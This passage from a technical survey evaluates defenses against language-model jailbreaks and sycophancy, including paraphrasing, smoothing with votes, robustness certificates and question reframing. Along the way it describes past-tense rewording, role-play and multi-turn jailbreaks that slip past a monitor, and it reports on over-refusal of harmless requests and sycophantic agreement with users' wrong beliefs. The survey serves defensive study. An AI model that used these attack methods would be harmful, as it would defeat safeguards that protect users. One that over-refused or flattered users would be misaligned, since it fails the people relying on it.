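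The target model may explain part of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B rarely complies with plain harmful requests, so a paraphrase may need to weaken the framing only a little for the model to refuse. Pu and colleagues found a similar contrast between two older models when prompts were paraphrased. AutoDAN never succeeded on Llama 2, which refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, but it still succeeded 71% of the time on Vicuna, which has weaker safety training. The rewriter in the 2026 test may also have refused many prompts itself or left little for the target model to answer. This is plausible because harmless requests were damaged in the same test.

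Neither Mia and colleagues nor Pu and colleagues tested round-trip translation or backtranslation. The results given here for those two methods come from models released in 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

### How a rewriter fails

The rewriter sometimes follows the prompt instead of paraphrasing it. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a harmless question, and the system then passed the answer to Vicuna as if it were the user's request. Vicuna thanked the user for the information. Prompt injection relies on the same error, and an attacker who knows the rewriter can exploit it. A conventional translation program should be less prone to this error because it isn't trained to follow instructions. Yung and colleagues also found that GPT-4 sometimes returned the original text instead of a paraphrase, in which case the defense had no effect.

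When the rewriter refuses a request, that helps if the request is harmful but leaves the user without an answer if it is harmless. Mia and colleagues measured over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, on 250 questions written to provoke it. With paraphrasing, the rate rose from 8.0% to 33.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.4% to 18.8% on Qwen3.5-4B. The additional refusals could come from the rewriter, the target model or both.

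Paraphrasing doesn't always have this effect. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), a Llama model failed 45 tasks without a defense, 39 of them because it refused. With paraphrasing, it failed 23, none because it refused. These were agent tasks, which probably include fewer questions that merely sound harmful.

The rewriter can also lose a detail that the user needed. Suppose someone writes:

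"Find a start time for a 90-minute meeting on Tuesday. Ana is free from 9:00 to 12:00 and Ben from 10:00 to 13:00. Ana is catching a train afterwards, so we have to finish by 11:45."

The meeting has to start between 10:00 and 10:15. Now suppose the rewriter produces this:

"When on Tuesday can Ana (free 9:00–12:00) and Ben (free 10:00–13:00) hold a 90-minute meeting?"

Any start from 10:00 to 10:30 answers the new question. If the target model proposes 10:30, the meeting ends at noon and Ana may miss her train. The target model has answered the paraphrase correctly, but the user never sees the paraphrase and so can't tell what went wrong. The rewriter's mistake is understandable, because the train looks like the kind of background story that a defense against framing is meant to remove.

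Such losses often matter in mathematics problems, where a small change in meaning usually changes the result. Yung and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 500 school-level word problems. It solved 435 in their original wording and 357 after round-trip translation, a drop of nearly a fifth, though they describe the impact as low. Long prompts are especially at risk if the rewriter has a length limit. Jain and colleagues set a limit of 100 tokens, which would force the rewriter to compress or cut off any prompt much longer than that. They also suspected that paraphrasing would do more harm to prompts that contain worked examples.

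The opposite mistake is to keep the manipulative frame, which can defeat the defense entirely, as the robbery prompt shows. This should affect sycophancy as well, because a faithful paraphrase of "I'm fairly sure it boils at the same temperature everywhere" still includes the user's belief. The rewriter needs to be told explicitly to leave out the user's opinions, since a simple request to paraphrase doesn't include that instruction.

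Finally, a rewriter can turn a request the target model would refuse into one it answers. Models learn to refuse from examples, and they refuse less reliably when the wording is unlike those examples. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that refusal training often fails to carry over to requests phrased in the past tense, although it carries over well to other languages. It suggests that this is because models represent the same idea similarly across languages but have to represent each tense differently. Training on past-tense examples can fix the problem.

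A year later, past-tense rewording still succeeded 13% of the time on average across the 49 models in Shen and colleagues' tests. It was the third most effective of 19 attacks, behind a random search at 24% and a well-known role-play prompt at 15%. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the highest possible score, so the rate of partial compliance was probably higher. Newer models weren't consistently safer than older ones.

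A paraphraser can make a request sound more respectable without changing its tense. In the robbery example, it replaced "steal" with "acquire" in one place. Such changes may be why paraphrasing made some models comply more often with harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Mia and colleagues saw the rate rise from 3.7% to 10.4% on Qwen3.5-4B and from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Pu and colleagues saw it rise from 8.0% to 14.3% on Vicuna but found no change on Mistral. Neither group established the cause.

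If weak wording is the cause, a canonical form should resemble the requests that the model learned to refuse, which are mostly blunt and in the present tense. Backtranslation comes close because it is designed to produce a short request and favor the most harmful reading, while a free paraphraser is not directed toward this form.

### What a rewrite costs

Estimates of the cost to ordinary users vary widely. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrase lowered performance on a test of general helpfulness by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Later measurements range from almost no loss to about half:

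| Measure | Source | No defense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality, GPT-3.5 (1–10) | Wang and colleagues | 8.71 | 8.43 |
| Answer quality, Vicuna (1–10) | Wang and colleagues | 6.80 | 6.69 |
| Win rate on general tasks, Llama 2 | Pu and colleagues | 69.6% | 34.1% |
| Usefulness of answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Mia and colleagues | 76.0% | 47.0% |
| Usefulness of answers, Qwen3.5-4B | Mia and colleagues | 76.4% | 48.3% |
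| Response time, Llama-3.1-8B | Mia and colleagues | 13.6 s | 41.5 s |
| Response time, Qwen3.5-4B | Mia and colleagues | 72.4 s | 131.1 s |
| Tokens per request, Llama-3.1-8B | Mia and colleagues | 298 | 1,097 |
| Tokens per request, Qwen3.5-4B | Mia and colleagues | 2,286 | 4,224 |

Mia and colleagues measured usefulness on the questions that resemble harmful ones, so refusals account for part of the loss, but probably not all of it. On Qwen3.5-4B, over-refusal rose by 16 percentage points while usefulness fell by 28. The answers mostly stayed on topic, with relevance falling only from 95.5% to 87.5%, but the overall quality score dropped from 67.3% to 28.5%. This is consistent with the paraphrases keeping the subject of a question but losing some of what the user wanted to know about it.

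The extra time depends on the rewriter and the length of the answers. In Wang and colleagues' test with Vicuna, paraphrase added only about four seconds to harmless requests that took 42 seconds without a defense. Backtranslation took 87 seconds because the target model answered twice. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds and lowered the protection rate against nonsense suffixes only from 98% to 96%. The punctuation rule in *AlcaTRAz* needs no second model, so the main extra processing comes from a slightly longer prompt.

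A service could avoid most of these drawbacks by rewriting only suspicious prompts. Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing prompts that a detector has flagged, so that a false alarm lowers the quality of the answer instead of blocking it. Their detector looks for improbable sequences of words. It caught practically every nonsense suffix and flagged a little under one in ten ordinary prompts. A fluent role-play is made of probable sentences, so this detector would usually let it through to the target model without a rewrite.

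## Rewriting many times and taking a vote

A rewriter that picks its words partly at random may drop a manipulative frame on one attempt and keep it on the next. Smoothing reduces the role of chance by altering several copies of the prompt, having the target model answer each one, and taking a vote over the answers. Engineers first used the idea for images, where a classifier labels many noisy copies of a photograph and returns the most common label.

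### Noise, rewrites, or both

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted smoothing to jailbreaks:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and alter each one at random.
2. Have the target model answer every copy.
3. Label each answer as a jailbreak or as safe, using a list of typical refusal phrases or a second model as judge.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise return one of the safe answers.

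SmoothLLM alters the copies by inserting or replacing random characters. This is effective against nonsense suffixes, which stop working when a few characters change. With more than six copies, random replacement cut the success rate of such suffixes from 98% to under 1% on Vicuna, a 2023 model. Two copies cut it to 13.9%, because a tie counts for the defense, so the attack had to succeed on both. The success rate of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks fell by only about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

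Random typos also make ordinary requests harder to follow. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the noise with rewrites meant to keep the meaning. Its system, SemanticSmooth, uses seven kinds: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The table gives the results for Vicuna. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of a user's formatting and content requirements that the answers met.

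| Defense | Nonsense suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
| Model screens its own answer | 4% | 30% | 30% | 28.7% |
| SmoothLLM, random replacement | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Vote, rewrites picked at random | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% |
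| Vote, rewrites picked by a trained network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Voting over paraphrases stopped no more of the fluent attacks than a single paraphrase did. The two defenses used different rewriters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the type of rewrite matters more than the number. Summaries did better, probably because they leave more out, but they can still keep the manipulative framing. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the summary of a PAIR prompt still cast the model as a character in a story and still dictated the opening of its answer.

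SmoothLLM also did worse against fluent attacks than having the model screen its own answer. Smoothing already needs a judge in step 3, and a system with a reliable judge could use it to block bad answers directly. The extra copies are worthwhile only if they work better than that, and only the trained network clearly did.

That network assigns each of the seven rewrites a probability based on the prompt. In training, it was rewarded when the model refused a jailbreak or answered a harmless prompt correctly. It learned to choose summarizing or reformatting for jailbreaks and spelling and tense changes for ordinary prompts, so in effect it is also a jailbreak detector. An attacker could presumably write a jailbreak that the network treats as ordinary, so that it gets only the spelling and tense changes. When Ji and colleagues ran attacks directly against the defended Vicuna, PAIR succeeded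 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 76% and 90% without a defense in the same test.

The past-tense rewrite is an odd choice in hindsight, since past-tense wording can itself work as a jailbreak.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. The system first damages each copy with random changes to characters and words, then repairs it with one of the seven rewrites. The damage should break the attack, and the repair should give the model normal text again. The newest of the four target models was Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024. In the table, AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines jailbreak strategies, and the "informed PAIR" column gives PAIR's success when it attacked the defended system directly. Erase-and-check deletes pieces of the prompt and refuses if a safety filter flags any of the shortened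 versions.

| Defense | Nonsense suffix | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Informed PAIR | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | not given | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 6% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 28% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth, trained network | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 16% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt and rectify, trained network | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 12% | 58.0% |

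The gain over SemanticSmooth is between one and eight percentage points in every column. Part of the good helpfulness score comes from a change to the last step. If most copies get a real answer, the system discards all the copies' responses and answers the original prompt. This protects ordinary users from bad rewrites. But the vote then only decides whether to refuse, as in backtranslation, and the original framing can still sway the answer.

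All these methods multiply the computation per request. In a test by Lin and colleagues, a request took 0.7 seconds without smoothing, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. Two copies defended against nonsense suffixes nearly as well as ten.

### What voting does to the odds

Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails as an attack. The system alters the copies independently, so the number of failures among N copies follows a binomial distribution. The probability that exactly t copies fail is C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose which t copies those are. The defense succeeds if at least half fail, so Robey and colleagues add up these terms:

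P(defense succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies and α = 0.7, the terms for t = 5 to t = 10 are about 0.103, 0.200, 0.267, 0.233, 0.121 and 0.028, which add up to 0.95. The vote therefore stops the attack 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a single altered copy.

With α = 0.3, the same sum is only 0.15. A single copy would stop the attack 30% of the time, so voting makes the defense worse. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. For ten copies, the break-even point is α ≈ 0.42, a little below one half because ties count for the defense. Adding copies strengthens the amplification, so with a hundred copies and α = 0.3, the defense would almost never succeed.

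The outcome therefore depends on α, which varies from prompt to prompt. It is high for a nonsense suffix but can be close to 0 for a role-play that already works on the target model.

Sycophancy raises the same problem, because a vote can average out differences between rewrites but can't remove a bias they all share. The judge in step 3 checks for harmful answers, so it would not flag a wrong answer about boiling water, but a designer could have the system vote on the answers instead. Suppose the user adds, "I'm fairly sure it boils at the same temperature everywhere," and each rewrite keeps that opinion. If the model agrees with the user on 70% of the rewrites, the wrong answer wins a vote over ten rewrites about 85% of the time and ties another 10%.

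### Why fewer than six copies certify nothing

α is unknown for a real prompt, so a system has to estimate it from the votes. Even if all N copies fail as attacks, which is the best possible result, α might still be below one half. In that case the result was luck, and a larger vote would probably go the other way.

If α were one half, N copies would all fail with probability (1/2)ᴺ, which is 3.1% for five copies and 1.6% for six. A two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so it takes six unanimous copies to rule out α = 1/2. The lower end of the interval is the p for which pᴺ = 0.025, which is 0.478 for five copies, 0.541 for six and 0.590 for seven.

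*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) recommends doing this arithmetic before relying on any voting defense. The threshold depends slightly on convention. A one-sided 95% bound needs only five copies, because it puts the whole 5% at the lower end. Under either convention, a split vote needs more copies than a unanimous one.

Even a passing result shows only that the vote on one prompt is probably stable, and an attacker can submit a different prompt.

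### What the certificates assume

A robustness certificate is a proof that a defense works against a class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried. Each proof needs an assumption about the attacks or a limit on what the attacker may change.

Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is a suffix and that it is k-unstable, meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. They can then calculate α, the probability that the random replacements change at least k characters of the suffix, by counting. Putting α into the binomial sum gives the probability that the defense succeeds.

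Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that real suffixes do not have such a sharp cut-off. On Llama 2, the attack success rate after k random character replacements was roughly 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls quickly and then levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε, and call this (k, ε)-instability.

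Kumarappan and Mehrotra work through a case in which an organization accepts ε = 0.05. By the formula above, the attack's success rate falls below 5% once six characters are changed, so k = 6. In a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters. On average ten of these fall in the suffix, and at least six do about 98% of the time. That makes α at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. They suggest ten copies for the defense to succeed with 95% probability, although by the binomial sum two would be enough.

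This is more realistic, but the certificate is now only as reliable as the measurement of ε. Measuring ε requires running a particular attack on a particular model, and a different attack can have a different ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR would need a higher k, and assume the attacker does not adapt to the defense.

The "guarantee" in the title of Lin and colleagues' paper is also conditional. They prove that a vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N). For ten copies and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89. They call the bound tight, but the exact sum shows that 0.7 is enough. The more serious gap is that they assume α rises at least in proportion to the amount of noise. That is plausible for a nonsense suffix, but nothing in the theorem supports it for a story.

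### Certificates for a limited number of changed tokens

Another kind of certificate covers any attack that changes no more than a set number of tokens. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives one for a detector that scores prompts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The system makes many copies of the prompt, hides each token in each copy with probability β, and averages the detector's scores for the remaining text.

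If the attacker changes d tokens, the system hides all of them with probability βᵈ, and the detector then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The attack can make a difference only in the remaining cases, so it can lower the average score by at most 1 − βᵈ. With β = 0.1 and two changed tokens, βᵈ is 0.01. Even if the original prompt had a perfect average of 1, the proof guarantees only that the average will be at least 0.01 after the attack.

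Chen and colleagues get a useful certificate from such small numbers by flagging a prompt as harmful when its average score exceeds 0.000046, the equivalent of one fully flagged copy in about 22,000. They used a million samples per prompt. With GPT-4o as the detector and a related scheme that replaces tokens instead of hiding them, the certificate covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced that average to zero in the configurations they checked. They chose the low threshold using harmless prompts, but they have no independent estimate of how many other harmless prompts it would flag.

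They argue that a much larger radius would not make sense for short requests anyway, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless. In their annotation, an average of 2.12 tokens could change before that became possible. A role-play, however, adds hundreds of tokens while leaving the request the same. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor substitute for the relation ≡.

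Chen and colleagues also tested defenses against an attack that has full knowledge of the defended system, using 50 harmful requests on three open models from 2023 and 2024. With defenses that don't use randomness, such as filters for improbable text and added safety reminders, the models refused at most 2% of the requests. With SmoothLLM, they refused 62% to 68%. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as evidence that SmoothLLM is safe. Its random copies make it hard to measure the progress of the attacker's search, so the search can miss prompts that would work. The true robustness lies between the level the certificate proves and the level measured under the best attack, and for randomized defenses that gap is wide.

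Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report far larger certificates. They trained Llama-3-8B to classify prompts with some tokens hidden, and claim an average radius of 14.6 tokens with 70% of the tokens visible. Their proof does not support this. If ρ is the probability that the visible tokens include none of the changed ones, the attacker can lower the leading label's share of the votes by at most 1 − ρ and raise the other label's by the same amount, so a certificate requires a lead above 2 − 2ρ. The proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet.

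When 70% of the tokens are visible, a single changed token has a 0.3 chance of being hidden. The condition in the proof then requires a lead above 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, but a lead in vote shares can't exceed 1, so this setting cannot certify even one changed token. The error does not affect the measured results, in which the success rate of nonsense suffixes fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

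Most of these tests used automated attacks on older models. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of how such defenses handle fluent jailbreaks on newer models. They collected 100 prompts, including role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and tested six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumes about attacks and what results to expect if fluent jailbreaks violate that assumption. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that attacks would succeed at least as often as without a defense, no matter how many copies voted. They predicted the same for semantic smoothing, and also that the votes on each prompt would be nearly unanimous one way or the other, because every rewrite carries the same intent.

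SmoothLLM used ten copies with 10% of the characters replaced, and semantic smoothing used seven rewrites. A third voting defense, self-denoised smoothing, hid 30% of the tokens in each of seven copies and had the model fill the gaps. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing | Erase-and-check | Filter for improbable text |
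|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% | 20% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 16.00% | 10.66% | 13.16% | 11.53% |

No defense lowered the mean attack success rate by more than 2.67 percentage points, and both SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing raised it. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense, attacks succeeded more often than with no defense. The votes under semantic smoothing were lopsided, as predicted. Also as predicted, attacks succeeded equally often whether erase-and-check deleted 10% or 50% of the prompt, because a role-play has no separate harmful ending to cut off.

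The lower mean for self-denoised smoothing comes entirely from Granite, where the rate fell from 56% to 28%. That drop is too large to be chance, and it doesn't fit the prediction well. Pratap and colleagues suggest that hiding tokens sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help a weakly trained model refuse. On Phi-4, the same defense raised the rate by 12 points.

The audit is stronger evidence that these defenses fail to help than that they do harm. Some of the 11 increases must be noise. A filter that only blocks or passes a prompt can't make a model more willing to comply, yet the rate on Gemma rose from 0% to 5% with the filter. That rise presumably comes from random variation in the answers or the judge's labels, and several of the other increases are no larger.

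The biggest increase, from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, has a p-value of about 0.03. Chance alone would typically produce one or two results like that in 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for this. They plausibly suggest that typos leave the story intact but make the text less like the examples from which the model learned to refuse. If so, heavier noise should make Phi-4 comply even more often, but they did not test that.

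Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defense, so the audit tests protection on only the other two, Phi-4 and Granite. The prompts were public, and the four models that refused them all may have seen similar ones in training. This could partly explain why the audit's results differ from the favorable ones Shen and colleagues reported for SemanticSmooth, though their attacks also included automated searches.

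Although the four models refused all 100 prompts, they often failed when Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four turns of conversation in a separate part of the audit. These attacks succeeded 75.7% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 42.1% on average. A monitor watching for signs of harm flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks. This part of the audit did not test the voting defenses, which treat each prompt separately and would probably miss a harmful request whose individual parts look harmless.

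Pratap and colleagues tested only attackers who don't know about the defense, so an adaptive attacker could succeed more often than these figures suggest. They also didn't measure how often models refused harmless requests under the voting defenses, so the audit can't show whether the drop on Granite under self-denoised smoothing came from recognizing harmful requests or from refusing more requests of every kind.

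## Having the model restate the request before answering

A vote over rewrites can't remove an opinion that every rewrite repeats, so the rewriter needs instructions on what to leave out. In self-reframing, the same model restates the message under such instructions and then answers it. For example, if a user writes, "I'm fairly sure water boils at the same temperature everywhere," the model restates this as "Does water boil at the same temperature everywhere?" and answers that question.

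The model can restate the request and answer it in one context or two. With one context, it writes the restatement below the original message and then answers, so the user's opinion remains in the context. With two contexts, a program copies the restatement into a fresh conversation and discards the original message. If x is the message and r(x) the restatement, one context gives the answer f(x, r(x)) and two contexts give f(r(x)). The invariance proof covers only f(r(x)), as it does with a separate rewriter.

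### Keeping or discarding the original

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, compared the two arrangements. Their method asks the model to extract the question and any unbiased context from a message, leaving out the user's opinion. They tested Llama-2-70B-chat on 200 trivia prompts in which the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one.

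| What the model saw when answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| Original message and restatement | 74.5% |
| Restatement only | 80.3% |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% |

Keeping the original request lowered accuracy by about six points, even though the model also had a clean version. The test was small and the model is old, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the algebra also suggests a drop. The instruction alone did little against the most harmful cue, a wrong answer suggested by the user. Accuracy in that case was only 38%.

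One drawback of discarding the original request is that a correct suggestion from the user no longer helps. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes make mistakes when copying long passages, such as cutting off the end of a poem.

### Restating to clarify or to expose intent

*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used restatement to resolve ambiguity. For example, GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days. Prompting it to rephrase and expand each question before answering raised its average accuracy on ten tasks from 65% to 90%. Restating can therefore improve answers even when nobody is manipulating the model. However, the method is wrongly designed for defending against framing, because its two-step prompt instructs the rewriter to keep all the information in the question, which would include the user's opinion,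 and the answering model then sees the original question as well.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, used this idea to defend against jailbreaks. The model first states the essential intention behind the message, with attention to safety and legality. It then answers the original message under an instruction to follow safety policy. Both steps happen in one conversation, so the jailbreak text is still in the model's context when it answers.

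Intention analysis cut the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak on Vicuna-7B from 79.0% to 2.9%. A simple safety reminder lowered it only to 48.0%, which suggests that stating the intention gives further protection. On Llama-3-8B, the reminder did almost as well as intention analysis, and both brought the rate close to zero. Helpfulness, measured by win rate on general tasks, fell from 78.8% to 69.6% for Llama-3-8B but hardly changed for Llama 2.

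Later results are less favorable. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) reports that intention analysis performed poorly on Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B against complex jailbreaks from AutoDAN and GPTFuzz. The instruction to state the intention is in the same prompt as the jailbreak, and the jailbreak can override it.

Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*, got similar protection without restating the request. Their method, ASE, has the model write out three ways the request could be part of an attack, plan a defense against each, and then answer the original request. Unsafe answers to jailbreaks fell from 6.3% to 0.7% on GPT-4o and from 79.5% to 6.0% on Gemma-2-27B. Intention analysis had an unsafe-answer rate of 1.0% on GPT-4o, but 97% of its answers were bare refusals, compared with 11% for ASE. Answers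 produced with ASE usually explained the problem and offered an alternative.

Rashid and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They tested general ability with exam questions and news summaries, which probably include few harmless requests that sound harmful, so it is unclear how much over-refusal increased. ASE keeps the attacker's framing in view, so it isn't a canonicalizer. Since it still succeeds, intention analysis may work partly by making the model reason about misuse, regardless of the restatement's quality.

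### Turning statements into questions

Sycophancy gives a cleaner test of restatement because the text to remove is usually a single clause. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) first measured how much the form of a message matters. They created 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, covering hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds.

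Each question had ten non-question versions. The claim and its negation each appeared as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction, with the beliefs and convictions in both the first person ("I believe") and the third ("the user believes"). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 graded every answer from 0 to 3 on each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and failure to challenge a flawed premise, for a maximum score of 15.

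Questions drew almost no sycophancy. Non-questions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points if the percentage refers to the full scale. Among non-questions, sycophancy was lowest for plain statements, clearly higher for beliefs, and slightly higher still for convictions. Wording a belief as "I believe" drew more sycophancy than wording it as "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then had models turn the non-questions into questions. In the two-step version, one model writes the question and passes it to another to answer. In the one-step version, a single model does both in the same context. They compared both versions with an instruction not to be sycophantic and with no mitigation. In these two comparison conditions, the model first repeated the message word for word, so repetition alone can't explain the results.

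| Treatment of non-questions | Coefficient | Odds of exceeding a given score, relative to no mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1.13 | 1 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step question | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The coefficients come from an ordered logistic regression, in which a difference of d between two conditions multiplies the odds of exceeding any given score by eᵈ. For the two-step version, d is −0.55 − 1.13 = −1.68, which multiplies the odds by about 0.19. Both kinds of question reframing worked better than the instruction. The two-step version had about half the one-step version's odds of exceeding a given score, which agrees with the System 2 Attention result that a model does better when the original input isn't in its context.

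Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" worked much less well, lowering the odds by only about a fifth, while the instruction not to be sycophantic halved them. Earlier work gave some reason to expect a larger effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *When Truth Is Overridden* that seven small open models followed wrong opinions less often when the prompt attributed those opinions to other people ("they believe"). But "the user believes" still tells the model what the person it is answering thinks.

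This weak result helps explain why the questions worked. If putting any distance between the model and the user were enough, the third-person version should have done well too. But that version keeps the user's commitment to an answer, which a question removes. A rewriter that reports the user's opinion will therefore probably leave most of the sycophancy in place.

One weakness of the study is that two of the three models graded their own answers as well as the others'. The graders also disagreed about how much sycophancy there was. Sonnet 4.5's grader coefficient was 1.44 above GPT-5's, a bigger difference than the one between one-step reframing and no mitigation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary notes that the grader affected scores far more than the topic did. The regression adjusts for the grader, so the ranking of the treatments is more reliable than the scores.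 Another weakness is that the mitigation test used only 176 prompts, presumably 16 questions in 11 variants.

Because the questions are debatable, the study can't show that less sycophantic answers were more accurate. A question also states no opinion for the answer to agree with, which may by itself lower the sycophancy score. Dubois and colleagues also warn that reframing could subtly change the meaning of a user's message, especially in conversations about mental health, and that some people want reassurance for good reason.

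### Imagining the opposite opinion

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, leave the user's opinion in place and have the model ask itself what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. They also propose a measure of sycophancy that needs neither correct answers nor a grader:

S = log₁₀((P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ))

P₊ is how often the model gives a chosen answer, say "yes", after a nudge toward it, such as "It is certainly the case." P₋ is how often it gives the same answer after the opposite nudge. The constant τ, one millionth, prevents division by zero. If the model answers "yes" 60% of the time after the first nudge and 30% after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of 0 means the nudges made no difference, and a negative score means the model gave the answer less often when nudged toward it than when nudged away from it.

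The formula exaggerates extreme cases. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one condition, which corresponds to choosing the answer about 93% of the time after one nudge and never after the other. If it had chosen the answer on just one of the 500 prompts behind P₋, the score would have been about 2.7.

To reduce sycophancy, Bhalla and Gligorić show the model ten worked examples and have it go through five steps. It gives its answer given the user's suggestion, the answer it would give under the opposite suggestion, the side general knowledge favors, the answer it would give if it ignored the user, and its final answer. The table gives S on debate questions when the user sounded certain. The scores without mitigation are averages over the four sentence types in their full results.

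| Model | No mitigation | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

(In their discussion of the method, Bhalla and Gligorić give different starting values for two models, 0.56 for Llama and 1.40 for Opus.)

Four of the six models ended close to zero. Gemma still answered yes 2.3 times as often when the user was sure of yes as when the user was sure of no. Haiku did the reverse, answering yes less than half as often when the user was sure of it. This isn't sycophancy, but Haiku's answers still depended on the user's view. The worked examples may encourage models to disagree with the user, because the first step does so in all ten, although the final answer agrees with the user in five.

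The improvement may not have come from imagining the opposite. Without mitigation, the models had to answer in a single token, while the five steps gave them room to reason. The five-step prompt also included an instruction not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić report no comparison with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which did not help Llama 2 in Weston and Sukhbaatar's test.

A model could also score zero by ignoring everything the user writes. To check for this, Bhalla and Gligorić added paragraphs of evidence to 100 debate questions and gave them to Claude Sonnet with the five steps. Sonnet still responded to arguments. After a nudge toward yes, it said yes 42–43% of the time without evidence, 57–59% with supporting evidence and 28–32% with opposing evidence. They tested only this model and did not report how far the same evidence moved it without the five steps, so the steps may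 have weakened its response somewhat.

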